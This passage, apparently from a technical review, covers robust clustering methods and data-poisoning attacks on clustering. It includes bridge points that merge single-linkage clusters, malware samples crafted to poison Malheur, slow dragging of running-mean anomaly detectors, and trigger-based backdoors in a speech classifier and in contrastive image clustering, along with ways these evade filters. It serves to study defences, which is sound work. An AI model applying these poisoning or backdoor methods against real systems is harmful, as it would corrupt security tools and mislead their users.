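Tuning makes these scores hard to interpret. De and colleagues either used recommended settings or chose the ones that gave the highest ARI, which requires the true labels. COMET has several settings, including the number of neighbours, γ and the cap, and an analyst with unlabelled data couldn't choose them this way.

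De and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how to adapt the objective to noise that follows a pattern. An adversary could plant a chain of bridge points between two clusters, and if the bridge points' copies stayed close enough together, COMET would link the clusters. A tight, remote group of planted points would do less harm. COMET would report it as a cluster if it exceeded half the average cluster size, but because k isn't fixed, this wouldn't force two real clusters to merge.

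### Fast k-medians for large data sets

Computing geometric medians repeatedly is slow on large data sets. Cardot, Cénac and Monnez (2011), in *A fast and recursive algorithm for clustering large datasets with k-medians*, avoid this by processing one point at a time. When a point z arrives, the algorithm finds the nearest centre m and moves it a step of length a towards z:

new m = m + a(z − m)/‖z − m‖

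With a = 0.1, a point at distance 5 and a point at distance 5,000 both move the centre by 0.1. In the corresponding online version of k-means, the hundredth point in a cluster moves the centre by one hundredth of its distance, so a point at distance 5,000 would move it by 50.

The steps shrink as a cluster gains points, in proportion to the number of points to the power −3/4. The algorithm then averages all the positions a centre has passed through, which smooths out its oscillations. Cardot and colleagues set the scale of the steps by first running online k-means and measuring the average distance from the points to their centres. They have no mathematical justification for this choice, but it worked in all their simulations. They expect it to fail if some clusters are much more spread out than others.

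The algorithm needs a number of operations proportional to kn, as k-means does. PAM, the most popular k-medoids algorithm, needs on the order of kn². Trimmed k-means sorts the distances in every iteration, which takes n² operations in the worst case according to Cardot and colleagues, and n log n according to Brunet-Saumard and colleagues. Cardot and colleagues applied their algorithm to the television viewing of more than 5,000 people, recorded every minute for 24 hours. PAM suits such data poorly because its centres must be data points, and each person's record consists mainly of zeros and ones.

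In simulations, Cardot and colleagues found k-medians competitive with trimmed k-means when outliers were few and only moderately distant. In one simulation, they placed all the outliers at the point (−14, 14), which is more like a planted group than random noise. The three clusters had centres at (−3, −3), (3, −3) and (4.5, −4.5), so the last two centres were only 2.1 apart.

They scored the methods by the average distance from each point to its nearest centre, the same criterion used to choose among starts. This score can favour a solution in which outliers capture a centre and the two close clusters are merged. An outlier left in the nearest cluster adds about 20 to the total distance, whereas merging the two close clusters adds at most 1.06 for each of their roughly 300 points. With 16 or more outliers, the captured solution therefore scores better.

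### Choosing k when the data contain outliers

Outliers can also change the number of clusters an analyst chooses. De and colleagues estimated this number with the gap statistic instead of giving k-means the true one. The gap statistic compares how tightly the data cluster with how tightly reference points without clusters would. On the brain data, the average estimate fell from five clusters to three as the noise rose from zero to 20 per cent, and the ARI of k-means fell from 0.28 to 0.19. Uniform noise makes the data look more like the reference points, which may explain the lower estimates.

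On another breast cancer data set, with 569 cases in two classes, the gap statistic gave an estimate of one cluster in every run with 10 per cent noise. K-means then put all the points together, so it necessarily scored zero. When Zhao and colleagues gave k-means the correct k on the same data without added noise, it scored 0.52. A poor score for k-means in De and colleagues' comparison may therefore reflect a bad estimate of k more than the effect of outliers on its means.

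Other rules err in the opposite direction. Zhao and colleagues choose the k that maximises

[average distance between centres/(k − 1)] / [average distance of points from their centres/(n − k)]

where n is the number of points in the data. Giving a remote outlier its own centre raises the top of this fraction and lowers the bottom. Take the earlier example with spread, where two clusters of 100 points lie around 0 and 10, and put one poisoned point at −100. With the real clusters kept apart, two centres score about 1,000, and a third centre on the poison raises the score to about 4,860. The rule therefore reports three clusters. The real clusters survive, but the analyst may take the outlier for a third group.

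### What robust methods lose on clean data

The table compares the methods on the same data with and without contamination. The first group comes from Zhao and colleagues' simulation, and the other two come from De and colleagues' tests.

| Data and contamination | Method | ARI without contamination | ARI with contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simulated clusters, noise tripled in 10% of points | k-means | 0.78 | 0.48 |
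| | City-block k-medians | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| | Geometric medians, all coordinates | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| | Sparse k-means | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| | Sparse coordinatewise medians | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| | Sparse geometric medians | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Brain tissue, 20% uniform noise | k-means | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| | k-means with median of means | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| | Convex clustering | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| | COMET | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer, 20% uniform noise | k-means | 0.52 | 0.40 |
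| | k-means with median of means | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| | Convex clustering | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| | COMET | 0.88 | 0.88 |

On the clean simulated data, city-block k-medians scored 0.10 lower than k-means. The median's lower efficiency can't account for much of that loss, because the sparse methods all scored 0.84 whether they used means or medians. With 100 points per cluster, the lower efficiency adds only about 0.025σ to a centre's standard error in each coordinate, too little to change many labels when the informative coordinates of neighbouring centres are 3σ apart. The loss more likely comes from labelling points by city-block distance and from the 190 irrelevant coordinates.

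Zhao and colleagues also ran the methods on eight real data sets without adding outliers. City-block k-medians beat k-means on four and lost on four. Its largest loss was on a set of 101 animals in seven classes, where k-means scored 0.82, k-medians 0.52 and the sparse geometric-median method 0.16. Most attributes in this set are yes-or-no, such as whether the animal has feathers. A coordinatewise median keeps only the majority answer, so unlike a mean, it can't distinguish a cluster with 60 per cent yes from one with 95 per cent.

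K-bMOM lost little accuracy when Brunet-Saumard and colleagues used it to reduce three photographs to 32, 64 or 128 colours by clustering the pixels. Its average squared error was lower than the best published result in four of the nine cases and at most 5.5 per cent higher in the others. The researchers used blocks of 2,000 pixels. Most blocks that large contain no outliers only if fewer than 0.035 per cent of the pixels are outliers, or about 90 in an image of 512 by 512.

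## Experiments in which an attacker chooses the poisoned data

A method that copes with random outliers may still fail against points an attacker chooses. Researchers have mostly built such attacks against hierarchical and density-based clustering, and only two of the papers discussed here attack k-means. These papers report no tests of medians, median of means or trimming, so we have to infer from each attack's design whether a robust centre would have helped.

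### One altered point that does not look like an outlier

In *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019) let the attacker alter a single existing point to make other, unaltered points change cluster. Their motivating example is AnDarwin, a tool that clusters Android apps to find plagiarised ones. If altering one copied app also put several other copies in the wrong cluster, the tool's users would lose confidence in it without knowing the cause.

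The attacker has the data but doesn't know which clustering algorithm the victim uses, and can only see how the clusters change when they alter the data. The attack takes the point in one cluster nearest to the centre of another and searches for a small change to it, so that as many pairs of points as possible go from sharing a cluster to being separated, or the reverse.

To keep the altered point inconspicuous, Chhabra and colleagues require it to have a higher depth score than the most outlying tenth of the data. In a single coordinate, a point z standard deviations from a cluster's mean has a depth of 1/(1 + z²), which is one half at one standard deviation and one tenth at three. They add the point's depths for the two clusters in each coordinate and use the lowest total as its score.

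They also prove that k-means is vulnerable to this kind of attack. The proof moves a point x from the first cluster, which has n₁ points and centre c₁, to the second cluster's centre, c₂. There x can't be an outlier, and adding it doesn't change c₂. But x was on the side of the first cluster facing c₂, so removing it shifts that cluster's centre away from c₂, to c₁ − (x − c₁)/(n₁ − 1).

Suppose the first cluster has 11 points with mean 0 and the second cluster's centre is at 10, so the boundary is at 5. The attacker moves one of these points from 3 to 10. The other ten points now have a mean of −0.3, and the boundary shifts to 4.85. An untouched point at 4.9 therefore switches to the second cluster.

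That switch moves both centres again. If the second cluster originally had 11 points at 10, the centres are now at −0.88 and 9.61 and the boundary is at 4.37, so any points between 4.37 and 4.85 will switch too. One altered point can start a chain of switches, but only if some other point lies close to the boundary. With the real clusters at exactly 0 and 10, as in the worked example, no unaltered point would switch.

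Staying inconspicuous greatly limits the damage an attacker can do. Moving the same point from 3 to −100 would pull the first mean to −9.4 and the boundary to 0.3, so every point of the first cluster above 0.3 would switch at the next step. A median or trimming would largely prevent that, but does little about the move from 3 to 10.

The altered point lies exactly on a centre, so trimmed k-means would keep it. If the method may discard one point, it will probably discard the attacker's target at 4.9, leaving that point with no label instead of the correct one.

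The median does little better. If the median of the 11 points is also 0, removing the point at 3 lowers the median by half the gap between 0 and the next value below it. If that gap is more than 0.4, the boundary drops below 4.9 and the same point switches clusters.

In a large normal cluster, removing one point moves the median by about 1.25σ/n on average, so the median moves less than the mean only if the removed point was more than about 1.25σ from the centre. In a cluster of 79 points on a line, the most extreme point on one side is typically 2.4σ from the centre. Removing it moves the mean by 0.031σ and the median by about 0.016σ. The median moves 0.015σ less, but its standard error is 0.028σ larger than the mean's, so an analyst who switched to medians to stop this attack would lose more accuracy than they gained.

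The table gives the results for each data set. The first two rows are for k-means, and the rest are for Ward's method, which starts with each point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the sum of squared distances.

| Data | Algorithm | Size of attacked cluster | Points that changed cluster | Share of data more outlying than the altered point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
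| Wheat kernels, Rosa to Kama | k-means | 79 | 2 | 28% |
| Hand postures, grab to point | k-means | 209 | 5 | 27% |
| UCI digits, 4 to 1 | Ward's | 181 | 24 | 10% |
| UCI digits, 9 to 8 | Ward's | 164 | 21 | 28.5% |
| MNIST digits, 4 to 1 | Ward's | 192 | 11 | 49% |
| MNIST digits, 3 to 2 | Ward's | 176 | 2 | 83% |

The k-means counts include the altered point, so the attack moved one unaltered wheat kernel and four unaltered hand postures to a different cluster. The data contain 70 kernels of each variety, but k-means produced clusters of 79 and 61 before the attack, so at least nine kernels were already in the wrong cluster.

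Poisoning often damaged the results of Ward's method much more. Ward's method never undoes a merger, so a small early change can redirect all the later ones, which may explain the difference. The data may also contribute, because the paper doesn't run both algorithms on the same data set.

A second theorem concerns an attacker who knows the victim's distance measure only approximately. Chhabra and colleagues conclude that, under certain conditions, a point that switches clusters under the approximate measure will also switch under the true one. However, they prove only that the difference between the point's distances to the two centres is greater than some negative number. The point switches only if that difference is negative, so a switch is possible but not guaranteed.

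### Altering many points at once

In *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2020), the attacker can alter many points. The attacker again has the data and can submit altered versions to the clustering algorithm, 110 times in most experiments. A genetic search recombines and mutates earlier attempts, favouring those that disrupt the clusters most with few, small changes to the values. The attack takes the points in one cluster that lie nearest to the centre of another and pushes them towards that centre.

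One set of experiments tested attacks on k-means with k-means++ starts, using 1,600 pictures of ankle boots and shirts, and 1,600 photographs of aeroplanes, frogs and cars that a neural network had converted into features. Another test, on messages from two newsgroups, attacked an ensemble that ran k-means 20 times from random starts and kept the result with the most compact and distinct clusters. In every case, agreement with the original clustering fell as the attacker altered more points or altered them more strongly. On both sets of images, k-means was more robust than spectral clustering, which groups points by their links in a similarity graph.

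These results don't show how far the centres moved. Cinà and colleagues measure agreement with adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They include the altered points in the calculation. If half of one cluster moves into another of equal size, the AMI drops to about 0.31 even if no untouched point changes label. In the boots and shirts experiment, the attacker could alter up to 60 per cent of the boots, so much of the decline may come from boots that now resemble shirts.

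Another of their experiments supports this reading. Several classifiers trained on clean images also misclassified images that had been altered to fool k-means. The attack couldn't have moved those classifiers' decision boundaries, so the altered images must have crossed the boundaries.

The comparison with the earlier attack by Chhabra and colleagues is more informative about k-means, because the attacker alters only one point. Cinà and colleagues caused the same numbers of points to switch clusters, two wheat kernels and five hand postures. They changed about three of the seven kernel measurements and about one of the nine posture coordinates, whereas the earlier attack changed all of them. With Ward's method on the MNIST digits 3 and 2, their better search raised the number of switched points from 2 to 12. The search switched no additional points with k-means, which suggests that one inconspicuous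 point can't distort a mean much more, although two small data sets are weak evidence.

Cinà and colleagues also found that the earlier attack produced images with pixel values above the permitted maximum. A range check would have detected these images, even though they passed the depth test. Clipping the pixels to the valid range reduced the number of digits that switched from 4 to 1, from 24 to 21 in the UCI data and from 11 to 9 in MNIST.

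The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact data. Alterations designed using one sample of boots and shirts also degraded the clustering of a second sample from the same source.

A coordinatewise median could do worse than the mean here, because small shifts in many pixels at once resemble the poison at σ in every coordinate, which moved the median farther than the mean. Trimming is also poorly suited to this attack, because the altered images lie between the two clusters rather than far outside them.

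### Attacks on density-based and hierarchical methods

*Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2026) speeds up this kind of search. Most of the data stays the same from one attempt to the next, so the attack clusters the untouched points once, then updates the result only for the altered ones. With 1 per cent of the points altered, it ran on average 27 times faster than the earlier approach on 4,000 MNIST digits and 84 times faster on CIFAR-10 photographs.

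The experiments mainly target HDBSCAN\* and don't include k-means. Like the related DBSCAN\*, HDBSCAN\* builds clusters by linking neighbouring points in dense regions. Villani and colleagues also tested the altered data on four hierarchical methods that differ in which clusters they merge first. Among these, single linkage merges the two clusters with the smallest distance between their closest points, complete linkage uses the distance between their farthest points, and average linkage uses the average distance between their points.

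The table gives the AMI between the clean and poisoned results in two tests. In each test, the attack that altered the larger share of points was also allowed to make larger changes. The captions give 20 Newsgroups as the dataset for both tests, but the text says one used MNIST.

| Target | First test, 1% altered | First test, 10% altered | Second test, 5% altered | Second test, 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
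| HDBSCAN\* | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DBSCAN\* | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Ward's | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Ward's method is the one in the table most similar to k-means, since it also measures squared distances to cluster means. It was among the most resistant to this attack, but the attack was aimed at HDBSCAN\*. When Villani and colleagues attacked Ward's method directly in the second test, its scores fell to 0.72 and 0.58, so a method can look robust just because the attack targeted a different one.

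### Bridging points and malware

Single linkage is vulnerable because it depends only on the closest pairs. Suppose one cluster has points at −4, −3, …, 4 and another at 6, 7, …, 14, and the method joins any two points less than 1.5 apart. The gap between 4 and 6 keeps the clusters separate, but one poisoned point at 5 merges them.

The bridge point at 5 hardly changes the k-means result. If it joins the first cluster, that cluster's mean moves from 0 to 0.5 and the boundary moves from 5 to 5.25, so no genuine point switches clusters. The median also moves to 0.5, so it has no advantage here. Trimmed k-means set to discard one point would remove the bridge, because it is 5 from the nearest centre and every genuine point is within 4.

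In many dimensions, trimming no longer detects the bridge. Take two round normal clusters in 100 dimensions with σ = 1 and centres 10 apart. Genuine points are about 10 from their own centre, and two points in the same cluster are about 14 apart. A poisoned point halfway between a member of one cluster and a member of the other is only about 8.7 from each of them, so it links the clusters more closely than most points within a cluster are linked to each other. It is also about 8.7 from each centre, so trimming would discard genuine points first. The neighbour-distance filter of Jiang and Zhou wouldn't single it out either, because it is about 13 from a typical point in either cluster, less than the 14 between genuine points in the same cluster.

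Biggio and colleagues tested bridge attacks on single-linkage clustering, using 990 images of the digits 0, 1 and 6. Two well-placed points, or 0.2 per cent of the data, raised the number of clusters from three to 100, the most the researchers allowed. Adding up to ten random points had no effect, because each one was put in a cluster of its own.

A bridge joins clusters, but the number of clusters rose because of how the experiment chose the cutoff distance. After each added point, it used the cutoff that gave the clustering closest to the original. Separating two bridged clusters takes a shorter cutoff, which also breaks up the genuine clusters. Choosing the cutoff this way favours the defender, since a real user doesn't know the original clustering.

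They also clustered 475 malicious programs by six statistics of their web traffic. With 5 per cent poisoned points, the number of clusters rose from about nine to between 20 and 25. Adding random points was again harmless.

Biggio and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that methods based on averages, such as k-means, would resist poisoning better, but they didn't test this. The example on a line supports their assumption for bridges. They also noted that a method that resists poisoning may still be vulnerable to obfuscation, in which the attacker hides their own samples in an existing cluster without changing the rest of the clustering.

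In the obfuscation test, the attacker gradually altered 100 images of the digit 3 until single linkage grouped them with the 6s. Many still looked like 3s to a person. When the images were altered further, single linkage separated some of them again, because the altered images had moved away from the remaining 3s and no longer formed a bridge to them. Robust centres don't prevent this kind of attack, because k-means mislabels a sample that lies nearer to the wrong centre even when every centre is exactly right.

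Attacking real software is harder than adding points to a table, because the attacker must build a program with the required features. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2014), Biggio, Rieck and colleagues attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malicious programs by the system calls they make. The attack could add actions to a program but not remove any, so the program remained malicious. A preliminary virus scan might have excluded a harmless program from the data.

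The experiment used 3,131 malicious programs from before September 2009, half to set Malheur's cutoff distance and half to test the attack. The attacker knew the data, the features and the cutoff. Adding 2 per cent poisoned programs reduced the number of clusters from 40 to 5, and adding 5 per cent left only one.

The attack was weaker on 657 programs from 2013 and never merged all the clusters. Malheur records only whether each action occurs, so an exact midpoint between two programs may not exist. The nearest available substitute was sometimes too far from both programs to connect them. The researchers therefore suggest that restricting the features could be a defence.

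In these tests, Malheur used single linkage, which doesn't compute cluster means that a median could replace. The researchers also turned off an approximation that first reduces the data to a set of representative programs, because it would have required a different attack.

All these experiments ran on stored data, and none of the papers documents an attack on a clustering system in actual use. Attackers do have an opportunity, though, because anyone can submit a program to public analysis services such as VirusTotal, where security teams collect samples.

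### Dragging a running mean

Kloft and Laskov's *Online anomaly detection under adversarial impact* (2010) studies a related target, anomaly detectors that keep a running mean of normal traffic and raise an alarm when a new point falls too far from it. Such a detector has one centre and updates it continually, so an attacker can move the centre in small steps without triggering the alarm.

Suppose the detector accepts anything within a distance r of the centre and averages recent accepted traffic to update it. A poisoned point just inside the limit pulls the centre slightly towards it, and the next one can then lie slightly farther out. If genuine traffic centres on 0 and a share ε of the traffic is poison, the detector's centre m settles where

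m = ε(m + r), or m = εr/(1 − ε)

With r = 3σ and 10 per cent of the data poisoned, the centre moves by 0.33σ. A running median would move by at most 0.14σ if the clean data are normally distributed, so it would help here. Trimming would add little, because the detector already rejects distant points.

The alarm limit also gives the mean some of the resistance it otherwise lacks. In this simple calculation, m stays below r as long as less than half of the traffic is poison. Above half, the centre moves so far that typical genuine traffic triggers the alarm, so only the attacker's points update the centre and it can move without limit. A running median has the same threshold.

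### k-means as a filter for poisoned training data

K-means can also defend against poisoning. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification System*, used it to remove poisoned recordings before training a speech classifier. The attack plants a backdoor, so the classifier works normally unless a recording contains a chosen signal, the trigger. In the main test, the attacker added a quiet clap to about 5,400 recordings of miscellaneous words and labelled them all "left". Without a defence, the trained classifier labelled 99.75 per cent of test recordings of miscellaneous words with the clap as "left".

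The filter first learns features from the recordings without using their labels. K-means then sorts the 85,511 recordings into 1,000 clusters, and the filter discards every recording whose label differs from the most common one in its cluster. A poisoned recording still sounds mostly like the word someone spoke, so k-means groups it with similar recordings, where the most common label differs from its own.

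| Defence | Attack success | Poisoned recordings removed | Genuine recordings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.75% | 0% | 0% |
| k-means filter | 1.72% | 99.57% | 7.42% |
| k-means filter, repeated on refined features | 0.25% | 99.72% | 5.50% |
| Perfect removal of the poison | 0.25% | 100% | 0% |

The refined features come from linear discriminant analysis, which computes directions that separate the labels remaining after the first round. The attack still succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time against two earlier filters designed for images.

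The filter has to remove nearly all the poisoned recordings, because a few dozen left in the data were enough to make the attack's success rate rise sharply. Removing 99 per cent would still leave 54. The filter was also less effective against some other trigger sounds. When the trigger was a bark, the attack still worked 22 per cent of the time.

When the attacker raised the clap from 10 to 50 per cent of its full volume, the filter removed only 0.02 per cent of the poisoned recordings, and the attack succeeded 99.51 per cent of the time. This is probably because the poisoned recordings formed the majority in their clusters. If the clap dominates the features, these recordings resemble one another more than they resemble other speech. The average cluster has about 86 recordings, so 5,400 poisoned ones could fill more than 60 clusters, in which "left" would be the majority label. Medians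 wouldn't change that label, and trimming wouldn't remove the poisoned recordings if they lie close together.

Thebaud and colleagues varied the trigger but did not test an attacker who designs the poison to defeat the k-means step. They found that using fewer clusters removed more of the poison at the quiet setting, but also removed more genuine recordings.

### Corrupting the features before clustering

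Analysts often cluster images by features that a neural network has learned, and an attacker can target the learning. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, attack systems that learn the features and the clusters together. Contrastive learning trains the network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image, for example cropped or recoloured, so the network learns to ignore the alterations and encode what the versions share.

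The attacker adds a small visible pattern to a small share of the unlabelled training images. If the pattern survives cropping and recolouring, it appears in both altered versions of the image, and the network learns to treat it as content. The clustering part of training then links the pattern to one cluster. Clean images still cluster much as before, but an image with the pattern can be assigned to the wrong cluster.

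Zhou and colleagues tested this attack on three image collections. The damage varied by collection, and accuracy on clean images often stayed high enough to avoid suspicion. The researchers also tried a defence that trains a second network to copy the first network's behaviour on a small set of clean images. This restored much of the clustering quality but didn't completely remove the network's response to the pattern.

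Medians and trimming act on the features the network produces. If the network places an image with the pattern in the middle of the wrong cluster, that image is not an outlier there, and the centres may all be correct for the clean data. The paper's defence retrains the network because the fault lies in the features, not in how the method averages them.
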